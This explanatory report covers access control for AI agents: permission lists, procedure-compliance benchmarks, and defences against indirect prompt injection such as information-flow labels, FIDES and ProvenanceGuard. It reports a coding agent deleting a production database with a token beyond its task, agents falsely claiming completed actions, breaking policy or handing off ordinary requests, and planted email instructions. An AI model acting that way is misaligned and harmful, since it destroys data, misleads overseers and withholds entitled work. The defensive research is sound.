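Refusal has a price, since some unlisted actions would have helped. For one such action, let $p$ be the chance that it causes harm and $C$ the cost of that harm. Let $q$ be the chance that it brings a benefit and $B$ the value of that benefit. Compared with refusing, allowing the action has an expected value of

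$$qB-pC.$$

Refusing is therefore better when

$$pC>qB.$$

Suppose an agent could email a client to move a meeting so that an employee can take a cheaper flight. The numbers here are invented. The email has a 60% chance of saving $50 and a 5% chance of annoying the client enough to cost the company $2,000. The expected benefit is $0.60 \times 50 = 30$ dollars and the expected harm is $0.05 \times 2000 = 100$ dollars, so refusing is better by $70. Allowing the email would be better only if the chance of harm were below $30/2000$, or 1.5%. But the company should permit a message reminding the employee to check in if it has an 80% chance of saving $10 of trouble and a 1% chance of causing $20 of confusion.

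If a company can estimate these values for an action, it can put that action on a list. The default has to cover the actions that nobody considered, and the average value of those actions may depend on one rare disaster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 unlisted actions in a year: 990 gain $5 each, nine lose $100 each, and one loses $20,000. Without the $20,000 loss, the company would gain $4,050 over the year, but with it the company loses $15,950. Someone who watched the agent for a few months would probably conclude that allowing unlisted actions was a good idea.

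This gets worse if the agent searches for ways around bans, because the unlisted actions it tries are then not a random sample. On the other hand, $B$ should include any harm that refusal would cause. If an airline cancels the last flight home at 11 p.m., a room in an unlisted hotel may be worth several hundred dollars to the stranded employee. In such cases the checker could ask a person instead of refusing. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the term *prescript* for a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgement before access.

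### An instruction without a barrier

The calculation assumes that refusing an action prevents it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, despite instructions against destructive commands. Leib (2026) reported the founder's account for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and the database was gone about nine seconds later.

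The agent had found a token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. The founder had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the hosting company Railway's explanation that the token had access to everything in the customer's account, so Railway's system accepted the request as it would have from any other program. Railway later restored the data.

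Reports differ on how broad the agent's instructions were. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a ban on destructive or irreversible commands. The rule the agent quoted afterwards, as Financial Express reproduces it, covers only destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the narrower wording didn't prohibit it, even though it was very similar to the acts that were prohibited. There is no good evidence that the agent was looking for a loophole. Its written "confession" isn't reliable evidence either way, since a model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it describes what happened.

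Either way, the instruction was only text in the agent's context, while the token gave the agent the ability to delete. If the token had only allowed the agent to manage domains, the deletion would have failed, whatever the agent had concluded about its instructions.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. The delay reduces $C$ because the customer has two days to undo a mistaken deletion, but it doesn't make the mistake less likely.

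### What prohibitions are good for

Prohibition lists still have advantages. They are often shorter, since a company can ban gifts to government officials in one line, while a list of everything a helpful travel assistant might do could run to pages. They also allow useful actions that nobody anticipated. During a rail strike, for example, an agent with a few prohibitions might book a coach, which a permission list might not have included. A prohibition list is probably the better choice where unlisted actions usually help and can't do much damage, such as when an agent drafts an itinerary for the employee to review.

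Some actions should be off limits whatever the task. A company may never want an agent to change the bank account that receives refunds, for instance. Prohibiting this once is easier than checking that forty separate permission lists all leave it out. Railway, for example, lets administrators disable certain actions for ordinary members across every project in a workspace.

The two lists combine well if a prohibition always overrides a permission. If $A$ is the set of permitted actions and $F$ the set of forbidden ones, the checker allows an action $x$ only when

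$$x\in A \quad\text{and}\quad x\notin F.$$

Actions on neither list are still refused. The prohibition list changes the outcome only for actions on both lists, which makes it useful when someone later permits more than they meant to.

A fixed priority also avoids a common source of confusion. Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg's *Simplify access control models* quotes research on systems in which access depends on the combination of rules and the order in which the system applies them. The quoted researchers thought this added tremendous complexity, and noted that many systems work without rules that deny access. If prohibitions always override permissions, the order of rules no longer matters, but exceptions become harder to make. A manager who wants to allow one forbidden booking has to change the prohibition itself, because adding a permission has no effect.

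### How permission lists become too broad

People notice when a permission list wrongly refuses something much sooner than when it allows too much. Saltzer and Schroeder counted this in favour of refusing by default, but it also creates steady pressure to widen the list. People complain about wrong refusals but not about overly broad entries, and the quickest way to fix a refusal is to add a broad entry.

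Suppose an employee needs to change seats, but the permission list allows the agent to "book a flight" and doesn't cover seat changes. An administrator in a hurry replaces that entry with "use the travel agency's booking service". The list is the same length and still blocks everything outside that service, but the agent can now rent cars, reserve hotel rooms and replace the stored payment card. A more careful entry would name the seat-change tool and limit its arguments. Even with the broader entry, a standing prohibition on changing payment details would protect the card.

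Software defaults can encourage the same mistake. Railway had narrower tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab admits that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* describes a similar weakness in Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS case. Cursor's safeguard for other companies' tools is to ask a person to approve every action, but it stops asking once the user puts the tool on the permission list. That one entry approves in advance everything the agent does with the tool, including actions the user has never seen it attempt.

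Portland State University's version of least privilege adds that a user or program should hold a right only for as long as it needs it. The company could make each new permission for the travel-booking agent expire when the trip ends. The administrator's hurried entry would then last a few days, and anyone who wanted it back would have to ask again.

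## How reliably agents follow procedures they are only told about

The instruction that failed in the PocketOS case was a line or two long. A travel manual has more rules, and if a company pastes it into the prompt without installing a checker, the agent has to notice which rules apply at each step and obey them. Several benchmarks measure how often agents do this. Most give an agent tools, written rules and a task in a simulated shop, airline or office, and record every tool call.

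### Right results and right steps

A benchmark can score a run by its outcome or by its steps. An *outcome score* compares the final state with the correct one, such as whether the employee has an economy seat to Chicago. A *compliance score* measures whether the *trace*, the recorded list of tool calls, followed the procedure.

An agent that books an economy seat to Chicago without checking the distance still gets full marks for outcome, because Chicago is 700 km away and the manual allows the flight. On a 300 km trip, the same agent would book a flight the manual forbids. An agent can also check the distance, book economy and stop, as the manual requires, but get the outcome wrong because it booked the wrong Tuesday.

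Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, measured both scores on the same runs. They tested seven open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) on twelve kinds of task with branches, loops and between 2 and 50 required tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so no model could know the answers from its training. If $G$ is the set of rules for a task, $V$ the set of rules the agent broke and $w_i$ the weight of rule $i$, the compliance score is

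$$C = 1-\frac{\sum_{i\in V} w_i}{\sum_{i\in G} w_i}.$$

Four of the models show how far the scores can diverge:

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance score | Checks passed on the overall order of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 15.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 68.6% |

Judged only by answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rank far above Qwen3-Next-80B, which was much better at keeping to the required order of calls. The compliance scores depend on how their components are weighted, and Elkoussy and Perez put about 73% of the weight on the order and number of calls. They think many ordering failures came from shortcuts, such as sending several calls at once when the procedure required one at a time. This may be harmless in an arithmetic exercise, but a travel-booking agent that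 sent the distance check and the flight booking together would commit to the flight before it had the distance.

### Successes that hide violations

In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, one language model plays a customer and the agent must serve them under a written policy. The benchmark mainly scores the outcome. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task, and then looked for violations in the runs the benchmark counted as successes.

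GPT-5 read each transcript and judged whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, had done what it claimed to have done, gave prices and dates that matched the tool results, respected the customer's stated wishes, and answered the customer's questions. A success counted as *corrupt* if it failed any of these six checks.

| Model and domain | Reported success | Success without violations | Corrupt share of successes |
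|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral was ahead of Kimi on reported success but behind it once violations counted.

These shares cover more than broken procedures. A corrupt success is also recorded when an agent makes a permitted refund but misdescribes the refund policy, or when it forgets to answer a question. A trivial misstatement counts as much as a forbidden refund. Still, actions against the policy were the largest category of GPT-5's errors in the airline tasks, at 35%. GPT-5 also often promised to take an action once the customer confirmed it, then never made the tool call.

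A language model judged the runs, and GPT-5 judged its own. Cao and colleagues therefore read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain themselves and agreed with the judge on about 94 to 95% of them, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. The check didn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

### Succeeding five times in a row

A company that books trips every day also needs the agent to get the same task right each time. Pass^5 is the probability that all five independent runs of the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. If every run succeeds with probability $p$, then

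$$\text{Pass}^5 = p^5.$$

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of them has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. That chance falls to 33% at a success rate of 80%, and to 3% at 50%. To have a 95% chance of five successes in a row, an agent needs a success rate of about 99% on each run.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the fall less steep. Suppose an agent always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth. Its average success rate is 90%, and its Pass^5 is also 90%, because it succeeds on the same nine tasks every time. For a given average success rate $p$, Pass^5 can be no lower than $p^5$, and it is that low only when the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. The company would much prefer an agent that always fails on one task to one that fails equally often on all of them, since it could send that kind of request to a person.

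*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) measured Pass^5 for compliance on 285 tasks in six domains, including office purchasing, airline cabin safety and telecom support, with manuals of up to 16,644 words. A language model wrote each task with a list of checks on the trace, and separately wrote a formal model of the same part of the manual. A logic solver then searched for traces on which the checks and the formal model gave different results, so that the system could repair the task or set it aside. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 passed this process and a manual inspection.

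They ran six models five times on every task. A run succeeded only if it passed every check. These are three of the results for the telecom tasks:

| Model | Success in a single run | Pass^5 | Pass^5 if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.8% | 45.2% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 45.2% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS 20.9B | 48.4% | 29.0% | 3% |

Claude Haiku and GPT-OSS succeeded about equally often in a single run, but more of Claude Haiku's successes were on tasks it always got right. With only 31 telecom tasks, the margins of error are 16 to 18 percentage points, so this difference could be chance. The gap between the last two columns is too large to be chance. Agents nearly always fail some tasks and nearly always succeed at others.

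When Cao and colleagues required four successes in a row without violations, the best result was 24%, for GPT-5 in retail. Without the condition on violations, the same model scored 58%.

### Acting before reading

The MANTRA runs failed 10,895 checks. In 58% of these failures, the agent never made a required call with the right arguments. In another 18%, a rule about order referred to a call that never happened. Forbidden calls made up 20%, and calls in the wrong order only 2%.

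The missing calls were mostly lookups, such as checking the inventory or reading the details of an order. In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item and charge the difference to a card. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, and correctly left it alone in all five runs. Two smaller models looked up the order once, immediately tried to modify it, and failed all five runs.

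Anand and colleagues also counted how often an agent changed something before looking anything up. This happened in 35 to 66% of runs on the cabin-safety tasks, depending on the model. It happened in only 0 to 8% of runs on the retail tasks, yet agents often failed those too. The swap example shows why, since the smaller models read something first but not enough. In successful retail runs, Qwen3.6 averaged 4.1 lookups and the other models averaged between 1.8 and 2.6.

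The 2% for ordering seems to conflict with the AgentLTL results, in which every model did worst on the overall order of calls. Part of the difference comes from how errors are counted, because MANTRA classes a skipped distance check as a missing call even if the rule was about order. The tasks also differ. Most MANTRA tasks need only a few steps, while an AgentLTL task can have dozens, with loops that call the same tools repeatedly. An agent following the three-rule travel manual is therefore more likely to skip the distance check than to do it late.

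### Stopping early and going in circles

Some agents stop before the work is done, like those in the travel experiments that never booked anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes answered the cabin-safety tasks in plain text without calling any tools, which accounted for 21% of its failures there. Agents in the customer-service domains often handed the customer to a human when, under the policy, they should have handled the request themselves. A company gains little from an agent that hands off ordinary requests, even if doing so looks cautious.

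Other agents keep calling tools without making progress. Kimi-K2-Thinking repeated identical calls in the airline tasks that Cao and colleagues studied. A small model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 50.5 tool calls per task in the AgentLTL benchmark and gave the correct answer only 13.4% of the time. It cycled through the tools and broke the ordering rules on each pass.

Elkoussy and Perez then trained this model on 300 simpler tasks. Half the reward came from its compliance score, a quarter from its answer, and a quarter from how closely its trace matched an ideal one. Its average number of calls fell to 9.1, its share of correct answers rose to 57.2%, and its compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775. It also improved from 7.7% to 46.2% correct on two kinds of task left out of the training, so it had learned more than a few fixed sequences. It still never solved tasks that combined nested loops with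 branching. Nobody has repeated this with a larger model or realistic tools, but it suggests that training can make a model follow procedures more reliably.

### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can also skip a lookup because its model can produce a plausible answer from training. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were in 16 public Python projects, and gave them tools to list and read the files. With an ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered correctly in about half their runs. In each of those runs, at least one name or number in the answer appeared in no tool result.

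The researchers then told the models to answer only from evidence they had retrieved, and otherwise to refuse. For the two larger models, correct answers with full support rose from zero to 0.3% and 3.4% of runs. Most of the other answers newly counted as supported were refusals, which pass the test because they make no claims that need support.

The test is strict, because a single unsupported file name fails it. But the models probably relied partly on memory, since they were right 52% of the time about the most popular projects and 24% about the least popular. Popular projects may also differ in size and complexity, as the paper acknowledges. A travel-booking agent might likewise answer from memory that Chicago is about 700 km from Toronto, without checking. It would be right because the distance doesn't change, but relying on memory for fares would lead to errors because they do.

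### Whether newer models do better

None of these studies tested the strongest models of October 2026, and the six models in MANTRA were all small or inexpensive. Results from older benchmarks, such as *SOPBench* (2025, also called AgentOrca), are even more dated. *SOPBench* has 663 tasks in five domains. It found that large reasoning models did well, that most models with built-in support for tool calls did much worse, and that users could sometimes persuade agents to break the rules.

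The similarly named *SOP-Bench* (2025), from Amazon, uses procedures that human experts wrote based on real industrial ones. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that the benchmark's public release has 2,163 tasks in 14 domains. It also quotes success rates of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet with the same agent design.

Such a gap is hard to interpret if the scoring is faulty. Anand and colleagues report in their MENTOR paper that the SOP-Bench evaluator accepts some incorrect traces because it doesn't check the relevant tool arguments. For the travel manual, a scorer like that could give a business-class booking the same mark as an economy one. Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared automatic scores with expert reviews on 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, including the successor to τ-bench, and found that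 they disagreed on 92 tasks (18.5%). A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one follows procedures better than the other.

The best evidence on change over time comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task five times. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They also used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions with no company policy to follow.

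One of their measures is *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $\hat p$ of the runs of a task, its consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2.$$

The measure is meant to be separate from accuracy, so it gives 1 for five successes out of five and also for five failures. Four successes out of five give only 0.36, and three give 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues combined this with other measures, such as whether an agent copes with a reworded request and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose considerably. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

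Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in varying order. Many were sensitive to superficial changes in wording, so two employees who phrase the same travel request differently may get different treatment. Agents improved most clearly at obeying rules, with the most recent models breaking τ-bench's constraints much less often than older ones. The most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

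*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models of any of these studies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 656 cases don't include a written manual. The agent has to work out what to verify before it issues a refund or changes a record, without seeing the list of required evidence. The results therefore show how well agents check before acting when nobody has told them what to check, and a good manual might improve their performance.

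When the researchers described a proposed action and asked whether to allow it, block it or wait, Claude Opus 5 was right 98% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 97%. When the models had to gather the evidence and take a single action themselves, in their makers' own harnesses, Claude succeeded in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 in 53%. In the runs where they attempted an action, Claude acted before the evidence was complete 39% of the time and GPT-5.6 46%. When they waited for all the evidence, they almost always acted correctly. When the right decision was to investigate and then do nothing, Claude stopped investigating too early in 35% of runs and GPT-5.6 in 30%.

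Lin and colleagues also removed a decisive record from each of 43 cases and gave the cases to three other models. The agents still acted in roughly half the runs. They acted much less often when the requester claimed to have already checked the missing record, as if the claim had made them suspicious. Warning the agents in their instructions that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe made no clear difference for any of the three models.

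## Limiting what the agent may read and where the data may go

The agents in these benchmarks often read too little before they acted. An agent can also read the wrong source, such as last year's travel manual, or send information to the wrong person. To prevent this, a company can declare in advance which sources the agent may read and control what happens to the information from them.

### What to declare about a source

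A name alone doesn't identify a source. "The travel manual" could mean the edition in force or a copy that somebody saved to a shared folder in 2024. A useful declaration also covers the version, the purpose for which the agent may read the source, how far the agent may trust the contents, and where the information may go. For the travel-booking agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Source | Version | Purpose | Trust | May go to |
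|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel manual on the company's policy site | Edition in force on the day of booking | Deciding what to book | Trusted | Any employee |
| Fare database | Prices less than 15 minutes old | Comparing seats | Prices trusted, airlines' notes untrusted | The employee and the travel agency |
| The employee's inbox | Messages from the last 30 days | Finding meeting times and addresses | Untrusted | The sender and recipients of each message |
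| Passport record | Current passport | Completing an international booking | Trusted | The airline |

If the company lowers its minimum distance for flights from 500 km to 400 km, an agent with the old edition of the rule will refuse a 450 km flight that is now allowed, even if it follows its procedure perfectly. The purpose of using the data also matters, because the airline needs a passport number to issue a ticket from Toronto to Chicago, but nobody needs one to compare fares. Whether a source is reliable is a separate question from where its data may go, since a client's email can be confidential and wrong, while a railway's timetable is public and reliable.

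### Withholding access outside the prompt

If the company only pasted this table into the prompt, the agent would still have access to everything and would just be asked not to use most of it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) points out that controls in the prompt rely on the same model whose judgement they are meant to improve.

Limiting access through the agent's credentials or its *connector*, the software that queries a source on the agent's behalf, is safer than telling the agent what to read. If the company gives the agent the password to an employee's mailbox and tells it to read only messages about a particular trip, the password still opens every message. A connector can hold the password itself, accept only searches for that trip and return only the matching messages. The agent can't leak a message about the employee's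 salary, because it never receives one.

A narrow connector gives little protection if the agent can find a broader credential elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did. The company also has to keep unrelated passwords and tokens out of any files the agent can open.

### Untrusted text in an authorised source

Even a perfectly enforced list of sources doesn't make their contents safe. If the company authorises the agent to read an inbox, anyone who knows the address can send an email with instructions planted for the agent. Researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the instructions come through a source the agent reads instead of from the user.

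*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send a private message to an outsider. A permission list may not prevent this, because the task requires reading and sending email.

Trust can also vary within one message. Mail servers can authenticate the sender's address, but the sender can write anything in the body. Similarly, a travel agency may vouch for the price of a hotel room while the hotel writes its own description.

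Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and use classifiers to detect them, but these defences only reduce the risk. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past a combination of two such defences every time and past 12 others with similar ease. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. Some researchers therefore prefer rules that still hold after an attacker has fooled the model.

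### How information-flow labels work

*Information-flow control* is an older technique from computer security that tracks where data came from and limits where it can go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding it on top of least-privilege access. It works in three steps:

1. Every item of data carries a label.
2. Anything made from several items inherits the strictest label among them.
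3. Before each tool call, a checker compares the labels with the policy and refuses the call if they don't satisfy it.

Costa and colleagues use labels with two parts. The *integrity* part is either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). The *confidentiality* part can be the set of people who may read the item. If a result $z$ comes from items $x$ and $y$, its label is

$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y,$$

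where $\sqcup$, called the *join*, gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. For integrity, this means that one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, it means that only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read $x$, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read $y$, then the readers of $z$ are

$$\{\text{Ana},\text{Ben},\text{Carol}\}\cap\{\text{Ben},\text{Carol},\text{Dev}\}=\{\text{Ben},\text{Carol}\}.$$

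It is hard to tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so the simplest systems treat the whole context as input to every call.

The policy can then contain two rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if its label is trusted. A call that sends data with permitted readers $S$ to recipients $R$ may go ahead only if $R\subseteq S$, meaning every recipient is a permitted reader.

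Suppose an employee tells the travel-booking agent, "Find the meeting address in the client's email, book a hotel nearby and tell the hotel I'll arrive at 11 p.m." The request is trusted, and the hotel may read it. The email is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the employee and the client. The labels work out as follows:

- The agent reads the email. Its context is now untrusted, and only the employee and the client may read anything based on it.
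- The agent proposes to book a hotel. This is a consequential action from an untrusted context, so the checker refuses.
- The agent proposes to send the hotel the arrival time. The hotel is not a permitted reader of the context, so the checker refuses again.

If the email had contained a planted instruction to book the most expensive suite, the checker would have blocked that too, without detecting the attack. But here the email was harmless, and the block left the employee without a hotel booking. Even the arrival time, which the employee supplied and the hotel needs, received the email's label.

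A company can relax the rules a little by allowing a call that sends data out if it satisfies *either* rule, as Kolluri and colleagues do. A decision made in a trusted context can then count as permission to disclose. That would help only if the agent decided to write to the hotel before it read the email.

Labels accumulate as a task runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the extreme case, in which every item carries every label and tracking them becomes pointless. It suggests labels that record how much information came from each source. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the labels of the others. In its tests, this removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven other methods, but its lead over the best of them, which removed 38.3%, was not statistically significant. No attack call got past an integrity check. But the estimates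 can be wrong, so this approach gives up some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Another solution is to keep untrusted text out of the agent's context. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the *dual LLM pattern*, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. They pass results through *variables*, which the privileged model can use by name without seeing their contents.

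For the hotel request, the planner could do this:

1. Fetch the client's email into a variable called `email_1`.
2. Ask the quarantined model to extract the meeting address from `email_1` into `address_1`.
3. Ask a search tool for the cheapest permitted hotel near `address_1` and store it in `hotel_1`.
4. Book `hotel_1` and send it the arrival time.

The planner can choose all of these calls from the employee's request alone, so text in the email can't add a fifth call. A malicious email can still supply a false address and put the employee in a hotel on the wrong side of Chicago. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this kind of weakness, giving an example in which an email manipulates the quarantined model into producing an empty summary, which the planner then sends. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision to make the call, but it would also block the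 real address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this pattern. Its planner writes the plan as code, variables hold the untrusted results, and labels determine where those results may go. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan can't depend on anything the tools return during the run. Such a plan works for the hotel request, but nobody can write one for "do whatever the client asks in her latest email" before reading the email. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data are, and *data dependent* otherwise.

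FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft, handles some data-dependent tasks. It hides a field only if showing it would make the context's label stricter, so the planner might see an email's date but not its body. The planner can also open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, and the checker may block its later calls.

FIDES also lets the planner ask the quarantined model a question about a hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. If the employee says, "Rebook my flight if the client has moved the meeting," the planner needs to know only whether the meeting has moved. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little for a planted instruction. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so the company's policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text. Even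 one bit can do harm, though, because a false yes could make the agent give up a flight the employee still needs.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o, an older model, and ran each experiment five times. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers removed cases where the benchmark's scoring was wrong, and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

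| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks stopped every attack, but the researchers had marked as untrusted every field the benchmark's attacks targeted. A company has no such list and has to guess which fields an attacker might use. The researchers also didn't count an attack as successful if it only changed some text without affecting the plan or leaking anything confidential.

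Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to about 50% for FIDES with label checks. Some of the failures were intended. In many banking tasks, for instance, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

On the travel tasks, however, FIDES did worse than the basic agent because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Label checks didn't hurt the basic agent there, since many of the tasks need only tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Costa and colleagues did not report results for models as capable as those of late 2026. Such models would probably handle variables better still, but they wouldn't help with a task that the policy forbids.

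FIDES's guarantee also covers only direct flows, in which data goes into a tool call, and not what someone can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If the agent books a wheelchair-accessible room only when a private email mentions an injury, the hotel learns about the injury without seeing the email. The researchers considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it as too restrictive, since it would essentially bar the agent from sending anything to a public destination after reading anything secret.

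### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons overstate how much labels hinder agents. The protected agents had to finish without help, while the unprotected agent could take any action, as if a person had approved it. In practice, many companies would require a person to approve consequential actions, and labels can help identify which of those approvals are unnecessary.

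They therefore measured how many tasks an agent completes with no approvals and how many approvals it needs across all the tasks it completes. They also built a new agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. FIDES's planner doesn't know the policy and finds out about a rule when the checker refuses a call. Prudentia's planner sees the policy and the labels, and has to justify opening a variable before it does so. These are the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

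| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia's advantage in approvals was larger. It needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8, but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

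Prudentia can also ask a person to *endorse* a text, which means marking it as trusted. If a client's email lists ten changes to an itinerary, the employee can endorse the email once instead of approving ten bookings. This saves time, but a careless click lets through ten actions instead of one. The experiments can't show how often that would happen, because no people took part. The researchers assumed that a person would approve the calls in successful runs and stop every attack.

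They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never needed to read what other users had written.

*Language-Based Agent Control* loosens the dual LLM pattern in another way, by letting a subagent call tools even after it has read untrusted data. Labels then restrict which calls it can make. The planner can therefore delegate a whole subtask, such as sorting out a hotel's cancellation policy, instead of asking one question at a time.

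### Asking for evidence behind a call

Labels don't show whether a call makes sense. An agent that has read nothing untrusted can still misremember Tuesday as Wednesday and book the wrong day, and the checker will allow it. ProvenanceGuard addresses this kind of mistake with *provenance checking*, which tests whether a proposed call is grounded in traceable evidence. It uses three stages to check each call that would change something in the outside world.

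First, it checks whether the tool suits the task. An agent asked to request $30 from a friend should not call a tool that sends money. Next, it looks for evidence behind the arguments. If $q$ is the user's request, $h$ the history of tool calls and results, and $E(q,h)$ the set of facts they contain, then every checked argument $p$ with value $v$ must satisfy

$$\exists\, e\in E(q,h):\ \text{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e).$$

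The value doesn't have to appear word for word. For example, "Get me there the evening before Tuesday's meeting" supports a Monday flight, but not "urgent client crisis" as a reason for business class. A check like this could therefore catch the excuses agents invented in the travel experiments. ProvenanceGuard exempts text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.

Finally, ProvenanceGuard checks whether the request allows more than one reasonable action. If an employee writes "deal with my Chicago trip" after the client cancels, the agent could cancel the flight or move it. A model lists the justified actions without seeing the agent's choice, so that it doesn't just rationalise that choice. If it lists several, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call, and the agent has to ask the user.

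She and colleagues tested this with 11 models as the checker, on recorded runs from two benchmarks. On Agent-SafetyBench, the models missed 44.3% of the runs that contained a mistake when given a single prompt to judge each action. They missed 14.7% with a single prompt based on provenance and 2.1% with the three-stage version. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the three-stage version cut the share of missed mistakes from 32.4% to 18.7%, and the share of successful runs it interrupted from 31.2% to 13.0%. The evidence on false alarms is thinner for Agent-SafetyBench, which had only 34 runs without a mistake.

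Unlike a label check, ProvenanceGuard relies on a model's judgement and gives no guarantee. It also counts tool results as evidence, so if a planted email contains a bank account number, a payment to that account has a traceable source. The company would need labels to stop that payment, and provenance checks to stop the agent from making up an account number.

### What data-protection law requires

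When a source contains personal information, the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires part of the declaration. Its *purpose limitation* principle requires an organisation to have a clear purpose for using the information and to use it in ways people would reasonably expect. Its *data minimisation* principle requires the organisation to use only the information needed for that purpose.

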